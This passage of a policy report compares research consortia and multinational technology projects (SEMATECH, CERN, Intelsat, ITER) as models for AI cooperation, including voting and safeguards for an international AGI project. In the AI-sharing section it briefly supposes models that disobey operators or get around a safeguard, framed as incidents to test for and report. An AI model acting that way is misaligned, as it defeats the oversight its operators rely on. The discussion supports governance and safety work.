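| Yearly budget | about $72 million | about $200 million | about $40 million |
| Government's share | 43%, as interest-free loans | about half, until 1996 | nearly all |
| Staff in the joint laboratory | about 100 researchers | about 400, of whom 220 on loan | about 40 researchers at first |

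### The VLSI project

In 1975 Japanese companies expected IBM, which dominated the computer industry, to launch a new generation of machines by about 1980, built with very large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, chips with many more components than existing ones. Leaders of the governing Liberal Democratic Party thought Japan had too many computer makers for each to compete with IBM alone, and called for a joint laboratory. MITI, the industry ministry, expected strong resistance. In 1971 it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs, and the partners had barely cooperated. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba disliked the new plan too, but they wanted the subsidy.

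The five companies argued for half a year about where to put the laboratory before settling on a wing of NEC's research centre. Choosing the research topics took about a year. They agreed that the joint laboratory would work only on "common and basic technology", such as ways of drawing finer circuits and growing better silicon crystals. Two smaller groups of companies did the work closer to products. Their laboratories were scattered among the companies and exchanged little information.

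Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from a government laboratory, managed the joint laboratory. He listed the researchers he wanted and asked the companies to lend them. The five companies each supplied one team leader and the government laboratory supplied the sixth, but no team came entirely from one company. Some problems, such as silicon wafers that warped, affected all six teams and gave them a reason to talk to each other. The companies continued to evaluate their own staff, so the researchers had less reason to fear that their employers would forget them. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who ran the consortium, drank with the researchers as often as he could to hear their complaints.

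By 1980 the project had built three kinds of machine that used electron beams to draw lines a micrometre wide or less. It had applied for more than 1,000 patents, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Most of the inventions still came from one person or one company, and researchers from different companies shared the credit for only 16 per cent of the applications. About fifty other firms, including Canon, helped build experimental equipment. Foreign manufacturers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking machines fell from 70 or 80 per cent to about 50 per cent. Tarui claimed that Japan had caught up with IBM.

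Sakakibara considers the joint laboratory the main reason for this success. But the study relies partly on interviews with participants and has no comparison group. The companies also had two or three times their usual research budget for semiconductors, and by one estimate they spent a quarter to a third of the project's money on advanced American equipment. They might have made much of the same progress if the government had simply given each of them a loan.

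### SEMATECH's change of direction

A decade later, the American chip industry was losing its market to Japan. Support for a consortium grew out of that threat and the recognition that no single company could develop the necessary manufacturing technology, according to a panel account published by the National Academies. The consortium, SEMATECH, opened in 1987 and built its laboratory in Austin, Texas. Its members included Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, and it turned away foreign-owned applicants.

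Each SEMATECH member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. This favoured large companies, since one with sales of $50 million paid 2 per cent and one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 per cent. Members also lent engineers for between 6 and 30 months. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it placed no limits on its members' own research.

SEMATECH originally planned to improve the manufacturing process in a pilot factory. It bought machines, tested them, worked out how to make ever finer circuits and passed the results to its members. But chipmakers compete partly on their manufacturing processes, so a company that taught its rivals how to produce fewer faulty chips would give away an advantage. Sharing knowledge about the machines was less risky, because the members bought them from the same outside suppliers and all suffered when those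 suppliers fell behind.

Around 1990, SEMATECH therefore began paying suppliers to develop better machines. Its spending on supplier projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget. An association of suppliers joined the consortium and took a seat on its board.

At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Suppliers and outsiders complained, and SEMATECH dropped the rule in 1991, though its members could still get new machines six to nine months before non-members. Companies that paid nothing now got more of the benefit. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned work on advanced manufacturing processes to hand out cash to equipment companies.

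Most SEMATECH members stayed. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that they paid more than before when the government subsidy ended in 1996. This is good evidence that they found the consortium useful, because they could have left. A more recent American consortium, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, never got far enough to show whether its members would keep paying without a subsidy. It was meant to link research with chip production, and CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* drew lessons for it from SEMATECH, but in 2025 the government took back the money from the organisation that ran it.

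### The Fifth Generation project

The Fifth Generation Computer project copied the organization of the VLSI project. Companies lent researchers to a new institute in Tokyo, whose director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, wanted people under 35 who were not attached to older methods. But the project aimed to build intelligent machines, and nobody had yet built one to match, so MITI and its advisers had to decide what the computers of the 1990s would be like.

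They chose logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, if the facts are that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule is that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer concludes that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. The project designed a programming language for this, and the companies built special computers that could follow many lines of reasoning at once. The largest had 512 processors.

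The machines worked, but ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster and cheaper, and few customers wanted a specialized machine that could not run their existing programs. In 1992 MITI made the project's software free to anyone. The project had cost more than 50 billion yen (roughly $400 million) and trained many researchers, but it produced no important commercial product. AI later advanced mainly by training models on large amounts of data rather than by reasoning from rules that people had written.

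This joint effort failed because the companies committed it to one technical direction before anyone knew whether it was right, not because they shared what they knew. Cooperation could not correct that choice. The companies avoided a worse loss because they kept their own laboratories and continued to make ordinary computers. An exclusive AI project that made the same mistake would have no such laboratories to fall back on.

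### Why lower spending is hard to interpret

Irwin and Klenow examined how SEMATECH changed its members' research spending. They considered two reasons for companies to join. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies do too little of the research that also helps their rivals, and membership obliges them to pay for more, so their spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop repeating one another's experiments, so their spending should fall.

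Suppose that 14 equal members each have sales of 100 and pay 1 into the consortium, and that the government doubles the total to 28. If u is the amount of a member's own research that each dollar of joint research replaces, then

fall in a member's total spending = 28u − 1

If u is 0.1, each member that pays 1 can cut its own research spending by 2.8 and learn just as much, for a net saving of 1.8.

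Irwin and Klenow tested this with the accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, six of which had been members. After allowing for each firm's usual level of research, its age and changes across the industry, they found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. A reduction of 1.4 per cent of sales came to about $300 million in 1991. Members' spending still rose, from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales, but non-members' spending rose more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent.

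In the example with equal members, a saving of 1.4 implies that u is about 0.09. The members would then have gained even without the subsidy, because each payment of 1 would have replaced about 1.2 of their own research. Irwin and Klenow similarly argue that sharing gives companies a private reason to cooperate and so does not justify a subsidy.

But research spending can also fall because companies are making less effort. Suppose a discovery costs 8 and is worth 10 to a company that keeps it secret. If every rival gets it too, competition passes most of the benefit on to customers, and the discovery may be worth only 3 to the company. No company will spend 8 to gain 3, so nobody makes the discovery and research spending falls.

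Avoiding duplication can even raise total spending. Suppose each of two companies must spend 30 on preliminary research before it can spend another 20 on its own product, which will earn 40. Alone, each would lose 10, so neither starts. If they share the preliminary research, each spends 35 and gains 5, and their combined spending rises from zero to 70. Flamm and Wang use a similar argument to show that we can't infer from a fall in spending what kind of research a consortium is doing.

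To tell these cases apart, a study has to measure what the research produced. Irwin and Klenow tried labour productivity, but it varied too much from year to year for them to draw a conclusion. Members became more profitable than non-members, by 5 to 7 per cent of sales. They may have saved money on research, but weaker competition could also explain the difference. A fall in the dollar and a trade agreement with Japan helped the industry at about the same time.

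The spending estimate is doubtful. When Flamm and Wang reran the original data, one published reduction of 1.04 percentage points shrank to 0.01. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Even after they added firms and extended the data to 1998, the results still changed a lot with the method. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

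Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, asked instead whether membership paid. They took a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993 and calculated the members' internal rate of return, which is the yearly rate r at which

sum of (benefit − cost in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t = 0

A company that pays 10 and gains 13 a year later has a return of 30 per cent. This return compares members' gains with their own costs, so it can show why they stayed, but it is much less useful for judging the value of the subsidy. If the government had also paid 10 towards that project, the total spending of 20 would have produced 13 for the members, and the project would have been worthwhile only if others gained at least 7. There is some evidence that others gained. Flamm and Wang describe a study by Horrigan which found that SEMATECH's technical announcements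 seemed to raise the share prices of some non-members.

### Evidence from many Japanese consortia

Studying a single consortium isn't enough to tell which features matter. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. (This is Mariko Sakakibara, not the Sakakibara who wrote the VLSI study.) They counted companies' patents in each consortium's target technologies before, during and after the joint work, and compared participants with similar companies that hadn't joined.

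Participants and non-participants both patented more after a consortium began, which suggests that governments chose promising fields or that the results spread to non-participants. Participants' patents increased more, and the additional gain was about 5 per cent in the strictest comparison, which used American patents to screen out minor inventions. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, had earlier found that companies which often joined consortia also spent more on research, the opposite of the SEMATECH result.

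The participants' advantage shrank in about the fourth to eighth years, when most consortia were ending, and then grew sharply. In many consortia, patents from the joint research belonged to the consortium rather than to the company whose researchers made the discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies waited until the consortium ended to patent the discoveries themselves. Researchers on loan to a centralised AI project would have a similar reason to save their best ideas for their employers.

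The study also measured how closely the companies' research overlapped. If each company's patents in every field form a list of numbers, then for companies A and B

closeness = sum of (A's patents × B's patents) ÷ √(sum of A's patents² × sum of B's patents²)

Consortia did better when their members' research was close, measured by how their patents were spread across fields. A company with 8 patents in lasers and 6 in materials has a closeness of 0.96 to one with 6 in lasers and 8 in materials, but 0.6 to one with 10 in materials and none in lasers. Consortia may have done worse when members sold competing products, but that result was much less certain. Consortia for basic research had better results than those for work near the market. Neither central management nor bringing together many different industries clearly helped.

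Companies therefore seem to gain most when they understand one another's research but do not rely on it to compete for the same customers. Complementary skills are still useful within a shared field, as they were among the VLSI teams. The money spent on a consortium had little measurable effect on its results, and Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that good design matters more. However, they could only estimate how each budget was divided, and errors in those estimates can hide a real effect of spending.

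Copying the design of a successful consortium does not guarantee success. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) describes how the government launched a series of new consortia when Japan's chip industry declined in the 1990s, hoping to repeat the success of the VLSI project. The industry never regained its former position.

### What AI companies could share

For AI companies, safety tests are the closest equivalent to SEMATECH's machines. Every developer needs to know whether its model could help someone make a weapon or would disobey its operators. A better test helps all of them without giving any of them a better model to sell. A joint body could write and run the tests and keep the questions secret.

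Security is similar. If one developer finds that thieves are using a new method to steal model weights, it can warn the others so they can block it, without revealing how it trains its models. Developers could also commission security features from Nvidia together, as SEMATECH's members did with their suppliers. This would work less well for Google, which designs many of its own chips.

Companies need a reason to report incidents as well as a place to share the reports. Suppose a company finds that its model has got around a safeguard. By reporting this, it would lose 3 through embarrassment, while each of five rivals would gain 1. The rivals would gain 5 in total, but the company has no reason to report. If all six companies promise to report such incidents, each loses 3 when it reports and gains 1 when a rival does. If they have equal numbers of incidents, each company comes out ahead by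 2 for every round in which all six report once. Irwin and Klenow describe this commitment, which needs some way of detecting companies that stay silent. Keeping the reports confidential would also help by reducing the embarrassment.

Training methods are much harder to share, because they are the AI equivalent of the chipmakers' manufacturing processes. A developer that knows how to get the same performance from half the compute can train a better model or charge less, so it would probably send only its second-best ideas to a joint laboratory. It might also worry about losing the staff it lent, since rivals already offer enormous sums for good researchers.

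Some safety research also has commercial value. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it more useful to customers. Developers may therefore share tests that reveal a fault but keep secret the training method that corrects it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading American developers already have a body for this kind of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has published reports on security, companies' own safety policies and testing models for dangerous abilities. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, an amount that OpenAI alone plans to spend on compute in less than two hours.

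Its most important step came in March 2025, when it announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Judging by the chip consortia, rivals can cooperate on roughly these subjects. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies share or whether the sharing has prevented any harm.

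The Forum has no equivalent of the laboratories in Kawasaki and Austin, where researchers from rival companies worked together for months or years. Executives at SEMATECH's member companies said its technology spread most easily through personal contact. The VLSI researchers were cold towards one another at first and became friends only by working together. Published reports can set common standards, but they are a poor way to pass on the practical knowledge needed to test a new model well.

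### A SEMATECH for AI

An article in The Fulcrum proposes going further with a "SEMATECH for AI", arguing that companies, universities and non-profit organisations are duplicating work while neglecting basic research. The consortium would develop tests of what models can do, study alternatives to large language models (the kind behind today's chatbots) and advance the frontier. The government would not pick winners or manage the research closely.

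The case for joint tests is strong, and they would not need a frontier-sized budget. SEMATECH's $200 million a year would be more than $500 million at today's prices, or about four days of OpenAI's planned compute spending. That could fund many tests but not competitive training runs.

Research on alternatives to large language models is a less certain prospect. It is basic and remote from current products, which helped the Japanese consortia. But a successful alternative would immediately become a valuable training method, and members would want to keep their best results to themselves. Nobody knows which alternative will work, so to avoid the Fifth Generation project's mistake, the consortium would also have to fund several small projects in different directions and leave its members free to pursue others.

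General work to advance the frontier is the weakest part of the proposal. Companies would have to share exactly what they compete on, and SEMATECH found this so difficult that it changed course. If the work succeeded, it could also speed up the race. A company that saved money by not duplicating experiments might spend it on a larger training run, and a government that wanted to slow development would then have funded its acceleration.

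The promise not to pick winners is also hard to keep. Member companies rather than officials ran SEMATECH's research, but the consortium still chose which suppliers to fund and excluded foreign-owned companies. An AI consortium would have to decide whether to admit small developers and whether a member could buy influence over the tests its own models had to pass. SEMATECH's fee scale suggests large companies would set terms that suited them.

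### What American law allows

Joint research can also expose companies to antitrust claims. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk, and *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (Link and Finan, 1997) notes that consortia multiplied after the Act passed. Courts must now weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition rather than condemn it automatically. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of their agreement, anyone who wins an antitrust case against them over the notified work can recover only the actual loss plus legal costs, not three times the loss.

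Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that set technical standards in 2004. AI companies could therefore build a testing laboratory together, or agree on a standard way to report incidents, with much less legal risk. They could still lose a case if the harm outweighed the benefits.

The Act does not protect consortium members when they exchange price, sales or cost information that the research does not require. It also does not protect most agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, such as a promise to limit their own training runs.

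Companies that operate in Europe must also satisfy European Union law, which has a separate exemption for joint research. Competitors qualify for it automatically only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 per cent. The largest AI developers would probably exceed that limit, and would then have to justify each agreement individually.

### Common problems and a known target

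Rival companies shared knowledge successfully when the work was some distance from their products. Safety tests, security, and incident reports meet that condition, so a consortium could take them on without waiting for a centralised project. The training methods that decide which company has the best model are too close to the product, so a government that wants companies to pool them would have to change what the companies gain from competing, for instance by making them joint owners of the result.

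The conditions about skills and suppliers partly hold. AI developers do similar research, so they can understand and use one another's results, but they also sell similar products to the same customers. They rely on the same few suppliers, although some of those suppliers also compete with them.

Only countries that are trying to catch up have a known target, such as the IBM computer that the VLSI project set out to match. A laboratory shared by Canada, Germany and Japan could study the best existing models to work out what it had to achieve. Developers at the frontier have no existing system to copy, which was also the Fifth Generation project's difficulty.

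## Dividing ownership and votes among governments

Companies in a research consortium can keep their best methods to themselves, but governments that share one AI project can keep much less back, because the project's main product is a single model. They have to agree on who pays for it, who builds it and who decides how to use it. Governments have reached such agreements over other expensive technologies. Four useful comparisons are the physics laboratory CERN, the satellite organisation Intelsat, the aircraft maker Airbus, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France.

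| | CERN | Intelsat | Airbus | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal to founding agreement | 1949 to 1954 | 1961 to 1964 | 1965 to 1970 | 1985 to 2007 |
| Founders | 12 European states | United States, European states, Canada, Japan, Australia | French and German companies with state backing; Spanish and British firms joined later | EU, United States, Russia, China, Japan, India, South Korea |
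| Payment | Cash, by national income | Investment, by use of the satellites | State loans, repaid from sales | Mostly parts that members make at home |
| Votes | One per state | Weighted by use | Partner companies, some of them state-owned | Unanimity on the largest questions, weighted votes on others |
| Division of work | One laboratory; suppliers bid for contracts | Suppliers bid for contracts | Each country makes whole sections of the aircraft | Several members make pieces of the same component |
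| Result | First accelerator in 1957 | Worldwide coverage in 1969 | First operating profit in 1990 | Cost up 80 per cent, about 18 years late |

### CERN

According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, twelve countries founded CERN because none could match American or Soviet science alone. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* reports that the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949, and that the founders took almost four and a half years to negotiate and ratify the treaty. If an AI laboratory took that long to set up while the leading developers tripled their spending on compute every year, those developers would be spending about 140 times as much by the time it opened.

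Each CERN member has one vote, however much it pays. The larger members can accept this because none of them pays for most of the laboratory. At the start, the two biggest contributors, France and Britain, each paid about 24 per cent. The treaty also forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results, so the members have no secret or profitable product to fight over.

CERN's member states compete for contracts. CERN normally buys from the lowest bidder, but a firm from a country that has received little work can win if its bid was within 20 per cent of the lowest and it agrees to match that price. This spreads contracts more widely without making CERN pay more.

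CERN's projects still run late. In 2001 a review found that its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would cost 480 million Swiss francs more than planned, about 18 per cent of the original budget. The machine started in 2008 instead of 2005. The members could wait because the US Congress had cancelled the only comparable machine in 1993.

### What a CERN for AI would do

Many people want a "CERN for AI", but *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, found no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. The paper sorted the competing visions into five organisational concepts. It proposed comparing their value, and the difficulty of setting them up, with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for assessing how much an organisation can keep of the value it creates. The five forces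 are existing rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes for the product, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers.

CERN would do well on such a test. It has had few rivals, a newcomer would need decades and billions of francs to compete, and physicists who want very high-energy collisions have no substitute. Its member states are also its main customers, in that their scientists use the machines.

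A shared laboratory that trained general-purpose AI models would face all five forces. It would compete with OpenAI and Google, developers of open-weight models could enter its market, its members could buy an American model instead, and it would depend on Nvidia for chips. A laboratory that specialised in safety testing or AI reliability would have fewer direct competitors. RAND's method is therefore more useful for choosing what a joint laboratory should do than for deciding whether "a CERN for AI" is a good idea in general.

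*CERN for AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, is the most ambitious European version. It proposes a computing budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years and several parallel lines of research into trustworthy AI. Each year's computing budget would be roughly a quarter of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

### How Intelsat's members reduced American control

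The United States could have built a satellite network alone, since it had the best communications satellites and the only rockets available to Western countries. But the telephone company AT&T was planning a system that would mainly have served rich countries, and the US government wanted one that also reached poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a network with other nations. According to Forethought, the founders signed a temporary agreement in August 1964, and the first satellite went up in April 1965. COMSAT had ordered the satellite before the agreement existed, so the project did not have to wait for negotiations to finish.

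Negotiators based each member's share of the votes on its expected use of the network, which they estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent. New members could receive at most 17 per cent between them, and the agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. On matters such as the budget, contracts or launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 points if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but could not block them if those three sided with the United States. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

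The Europeans accepted American control because the 1964 agreement was temporary and committed the United States to new negotiations, which began in 1969. Japan and Australia drafted the compromise that became the basis of the permanent agreement, and delegates could amend the unresolved parts by a two-thirds majority. The new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and created a procedure for members to set up separate regional systems, which the temporary agreement had not allowed.

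Both sides had expected this. The Americans knew their technological lead would shrink, and they cared most about the early choice of satellite. Forethought's proposed AGI project has a similar clause, which requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That promise may be less reliable. European countries could expect to know more about satellites in 1973 than in 1964, but a country that controls AGI might be far stronger five years later than when it signed, and would then have little reason to give up votes.

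The United States had power through its rockets as well as its votes. When France and West Germany needed a rocket for their Symphonie communications satellite, the United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only if they did not use it to compete with Intelsat. The dispute strengthened the case for Ariane, Europe's own rocket. If a member of an AI project depended on another country's data centres, it would be in a similar position, and building its own would take years.

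### Did Airbus pay?

Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* traces Airbus to a working group that the French, British and German governments set up in 1965. In 1967 the three governments agreed to pay the whole cost of developing the company's first aircraft. Britain left in 1969 and rejoined ten years later, but a British firm continued to make the wings.

The governments lent the partners money on easy terms, and the partners repaid it through a royalty on each aircraft they sold. If an aircraft sold badly, the governments bore much of the loss. American Compass (2023) reports that this "launch aid" had exceeded $22 billion by 2018 and that Airbus needed 20 years to make its first operating profit. Governments could likewise lend to a shared AI developer in return for a royalty on its revenue, but few models earn money for as long as an aircraft does.

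In 1995, Neven and Seabright simulated the aircraft market and estimated that the governments would earn a comfortable return. Most of the gain came from profits that Boeing would otherwise have made. Airlines and passengers gained only modestly from the extra competition, because splitting the market raised production costs and weakened a third manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. Looking back ten years later in *National and European Champions*, Seabright concludes that such subsidies may make sense for Europe but are self-defeating for the world as a whole.

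Subsidies also lowered aircraft prices. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, estimated the demand for large aircraft from the prices, sales and features of models sold between 1969 and 1998. They found that prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after a 1992 agreement limited American and European subsidies, which is consistent with a 5 per cent increase in the cost of building each aircraft. An earlier version of the paper put the price rise at 3 per cent and the cost increase at 7.5 per cent, so the cost estimate is sensitive to the method. Under either estimate, airlines, including American ones, had received part of the subsidy through lower prices.

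Irwin and Pavcnik also estimated that Airbus's very large A380 would take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range market from Boeing's 747, but even more from Airbus's own aircraft. A shared AI company could similarly take customers from its members' national developers, such as Mistral, before it took any from OpenAI.

Seabright thinks that few industries suit the Airbus model. Aircraft cost a great deal to develop, become cheaper to build in large numbers, and have to meet fairly simple requirements. Airlines want to carry a given number of passengers a given distance, safely and with little fuel. A manufacturer therefore needs commitment and money more than flexibility. AI pre-training also requires a large investment before the first sale, but customers want AI for thousands of different tasks, and the best way to provide it keeps changing. A company that could rely on its governments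 for 20 years might keep improving a kind of model that nobody wanted any more.

### Why sharing out the work costs more

Governments like to spend their money at home. The European Space Agency writes this into its rules as "geographical return", which gives each country's firms contracts in proportion to what the country pays in. Suppose three countries each pay a third of the cost of a machine, and their firms could make its parts at these prices:

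| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Vessel | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Cooling | 100 | 125 | 120 |

If the cheapest firm wins each contract, country A makes everything for 300. If every country must make one part, the cheapest division gives A the magnets, B the vessel and C the cooling, for a total of 330. But every country may want experience with every part. If each country makes a third of every part, the machine costs about 352, 17 per cent more than if A makes everything.

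The true cost is higher, because small production runs are inefficient. A National Academies study reproduces McDonnell Douglas estimates that an aircraft's unit cost rises by 10 per cent if the manufacturer makes a quarter fewer and by 35 per cent if it makes half as many. The company was competing with Airbus and had a reason to stress this point, but economies of scale in aircraft are certainly large.

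The pieces also have to fit together. In 2006 Airbus found that wiring from Hamburg did not fit the A380s it was assembling in Toulouse, partly because engineers at the two sites used different versions of the same design software. The first delivery was more than a year late, and Airbus's parent company expected to lose €4.8 billion of profit by 2010. Airbus had this problem even though it normally divides its work sensibly, with British factories making complete wings and French ones making the cockpit.

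ITER's members divided the work much less efficiently. They contribute mainly parts rather than money, and each insisted on making critical components. As a result, six of them are making pieces of the magnets, three share the exhaust system and two share the cooling system. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which summarises reporting by The Economist, puts the rise in ITER's cost at $18 billion to $32.4 billion. The members originally planned to finish it in 2016 and now expect full operation in 2039.

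Some of the delay came from a mistake that a national project could also have made. Tests in late 2021 revealed leaks in the pipes that cool the reactor's thermal shield. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* explains that welding stress and chlorine residue from silver plating had cracked the pipes, and that ITER decided to replace all 23 kilometres of them. Six of the nine sections of the reactor vessel are now in place, and World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported in October that Europe had finished making its share. The first experiments should begin in 2034. By then private companies may have overtaken ITER, since the American start-up Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to reach that stage by 2027.

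Members are harder to expel when they contribute components rather than money. Russia still supplies ITER despite European sanctions (Euronews, *Europe has cut ties with Russia*, 2026). ITER's director-general told The Economist that any member's contribution can be replaced, but that finding substitutes can cause delays.

Sharing out contracts can still be worthwhile if it persuades governments to pay more. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* argues that the geographical return rule built up Europe's space industry and that governments would be hard to persuade to contribute without it. Eurospace represents the companies that receive the contracts, but its argument is reasonable, because a rule that raises costs by 17 per cent leaves the project better off if it raises contributions by more than 17 per cent. ESA is nevertheless reviewing the rule, according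 to Aviation Week's *ESA Reviews Controversial Work Share Rule*.

An AI project could divide some work among countries at little extra cost. Each could host its own data centre, test models in its own languages or adapt a common model for local use. Dividing a single training run among several countries would be much more like dividing the production of ITER's magnets, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and a fault at one site could delay the others.

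### Votes in an Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's design would let the United States run the project day to day while giving its allies influence over a few major decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as a way to make the project acceptable to the Americans and keep bureaucracy from stalling it. Whether the allies would have that influence depends on who can vote.

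The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that obeyed the project's rules without joining it would receive 10 per cent. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would always have. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

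If every share carries a vote, the United States needs 14.7 more percentage points to reach two-thirds. The eight other founders could only just supply them, since all nine together have 67 per cent. If one of the larger founders refused, the United States would need support from other countries. The 14.7 points are about 31 per cent of the votes it would not hold, almost exactly the proportion it needed for important decisions in Intelsat.

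But the design gives companies no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American share would be

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent

The United States would then have two-thirds by itself. Forethought's draft treaty is also unclear about whether the 10 per cent for countries outside the project carries any influence over decisions, because it lists such influence only as a benefit of membership. The table shows how much this matters.

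| Which shares carry votes | Total votes | US share | US and all other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except 23 that companies own | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| All except the 10 for outside countries | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Neither the 23 nor the 10 | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

If the outside countries have no votes, companies need to buy only 12 of the 23 percentage points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes. The United States could also have two-thirds from the first day, because the 23 per cent may carry no votes until someone buys it. It would then hold that majority while the project made early decisions, such as which company should build the models. Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes from other members, however large the American share was.

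When the United States has two-thirds of the votes, the only restraint on it is the number of founders that must agree to a major decision. Even with the support of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, it would need a sixth founder. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could therefore block a major decision by voting together.

MacAskill's summary includes the count of founders, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. Under that draft, the United States might be able to choose the developer, release a model and decide which countries had broken the rules without any ally's support. Amendments are also major decisions, so the United States could change the voting rules too. This may be an oversight, and it is easy to correct. The treaty could include the count of founders and require the same count to remove it.

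The list of major decisions covers deploying a model and the limits on its goals and behaviour, but it also omits the size and timing of training runs, so the United States could order a larger run by simple majority. Its allies could restrain it only through the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote. They would have to write the conditions for a pause into that policy beforehand, because they might not have the votes to demand one later.

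The smallest founders could also be left off the board of governors, which is for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the eight divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 per cent, so it would be one of the nine founders but have no seat on the board.

### If the host takes over

Votes protect members only while the host government respects them. With half of the project's computing on its soil, the United States might be tempted to keep the finished system for itself. Suppose that a host which keeps the agreement gets a share s of the project's value, while a host that takes over keeps a fraction k of that value after losing its partners and some of the equipment. If only money matters, it has a reason to take over when

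k > s

With a 52 per cent share, the United States would gain from a takeover unless the allies could destroy at least 48 per cent of the value. If its share fell to 40 per cent, as in Intelsat, they would have to destroy 60 per cent. So the more the allies own, the stronger their safeguards have to be. A government that wanted sole control for military reasons might accept even larger losses.

MacAskill's first safeguard is the founders' shutdown switches. A switch that sends a signal to stop is weak, because the host can cut the connection. Bostrom's version requires continuing approval from abroad, so it is harder to defeat this way. The host would have to alter the chips themselves, which it might manage with physical possession and enough time.

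More switches also make an accidental or malicious shutdown more likely. If each of nine governments had a 2 per cent chance a year of using its switch wrongly, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 17 per cent (1 − 0.98^9). The founders could require several governments to act together, but the host would then need to win over fewer of them to block a shutdown. MacAskill accepts that the United States might refuse the switches altogether, and mentions a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States seized its half of the computing power and the other founders destroyed theirs, it would lose about six months of growth at the fourfold yearly rate, which might not deter it.

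The second safeguard is the divided model weights, which six of the nine founders would have to unlock together. A method called secret sharing makes this possible. In a version where any two of three countries can unlock a model, let the key be 7. Someone picks another secret number, say 3, and gives each country one point on the line

y = 7 + 3x

The countries receive 10, 13 and 16, the values of y when x is 1, 2 and 3. Any two countries can work out the line and find that y is 7 when x is 0. One country can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require six of nine shares, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which five shares reveal nothing about the key. The founders could lose up to three shares without losing the model.

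Secret sharing protects a model's weights in storage. To run the model, the data centre has to unlock the weights and load them into its chips, where a host that controls the building may be able to copy them. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work, but the founders would have to trust that nobody had found a way round the protection. The project would be most exposed when its best model was most valuable and running all the time.

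If an American company built the models, neither safeguard would stop its researchers from using what they had learned to train a similar model on the chips that remained in the United States. The allies could respond by refusing to supply more chips or the Dutch machines for making them. That threat is stronger than anything Europe had in the 1960s, because the United States did not depend on its allies for satellites. But a refusal would take effect only as the existing chips became outdated. The safeguards could therefore make a takeover slower and more expensive, and give the other members time to respond, but they could not rule one out.

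### Similar partners, divisible gains and time to wait

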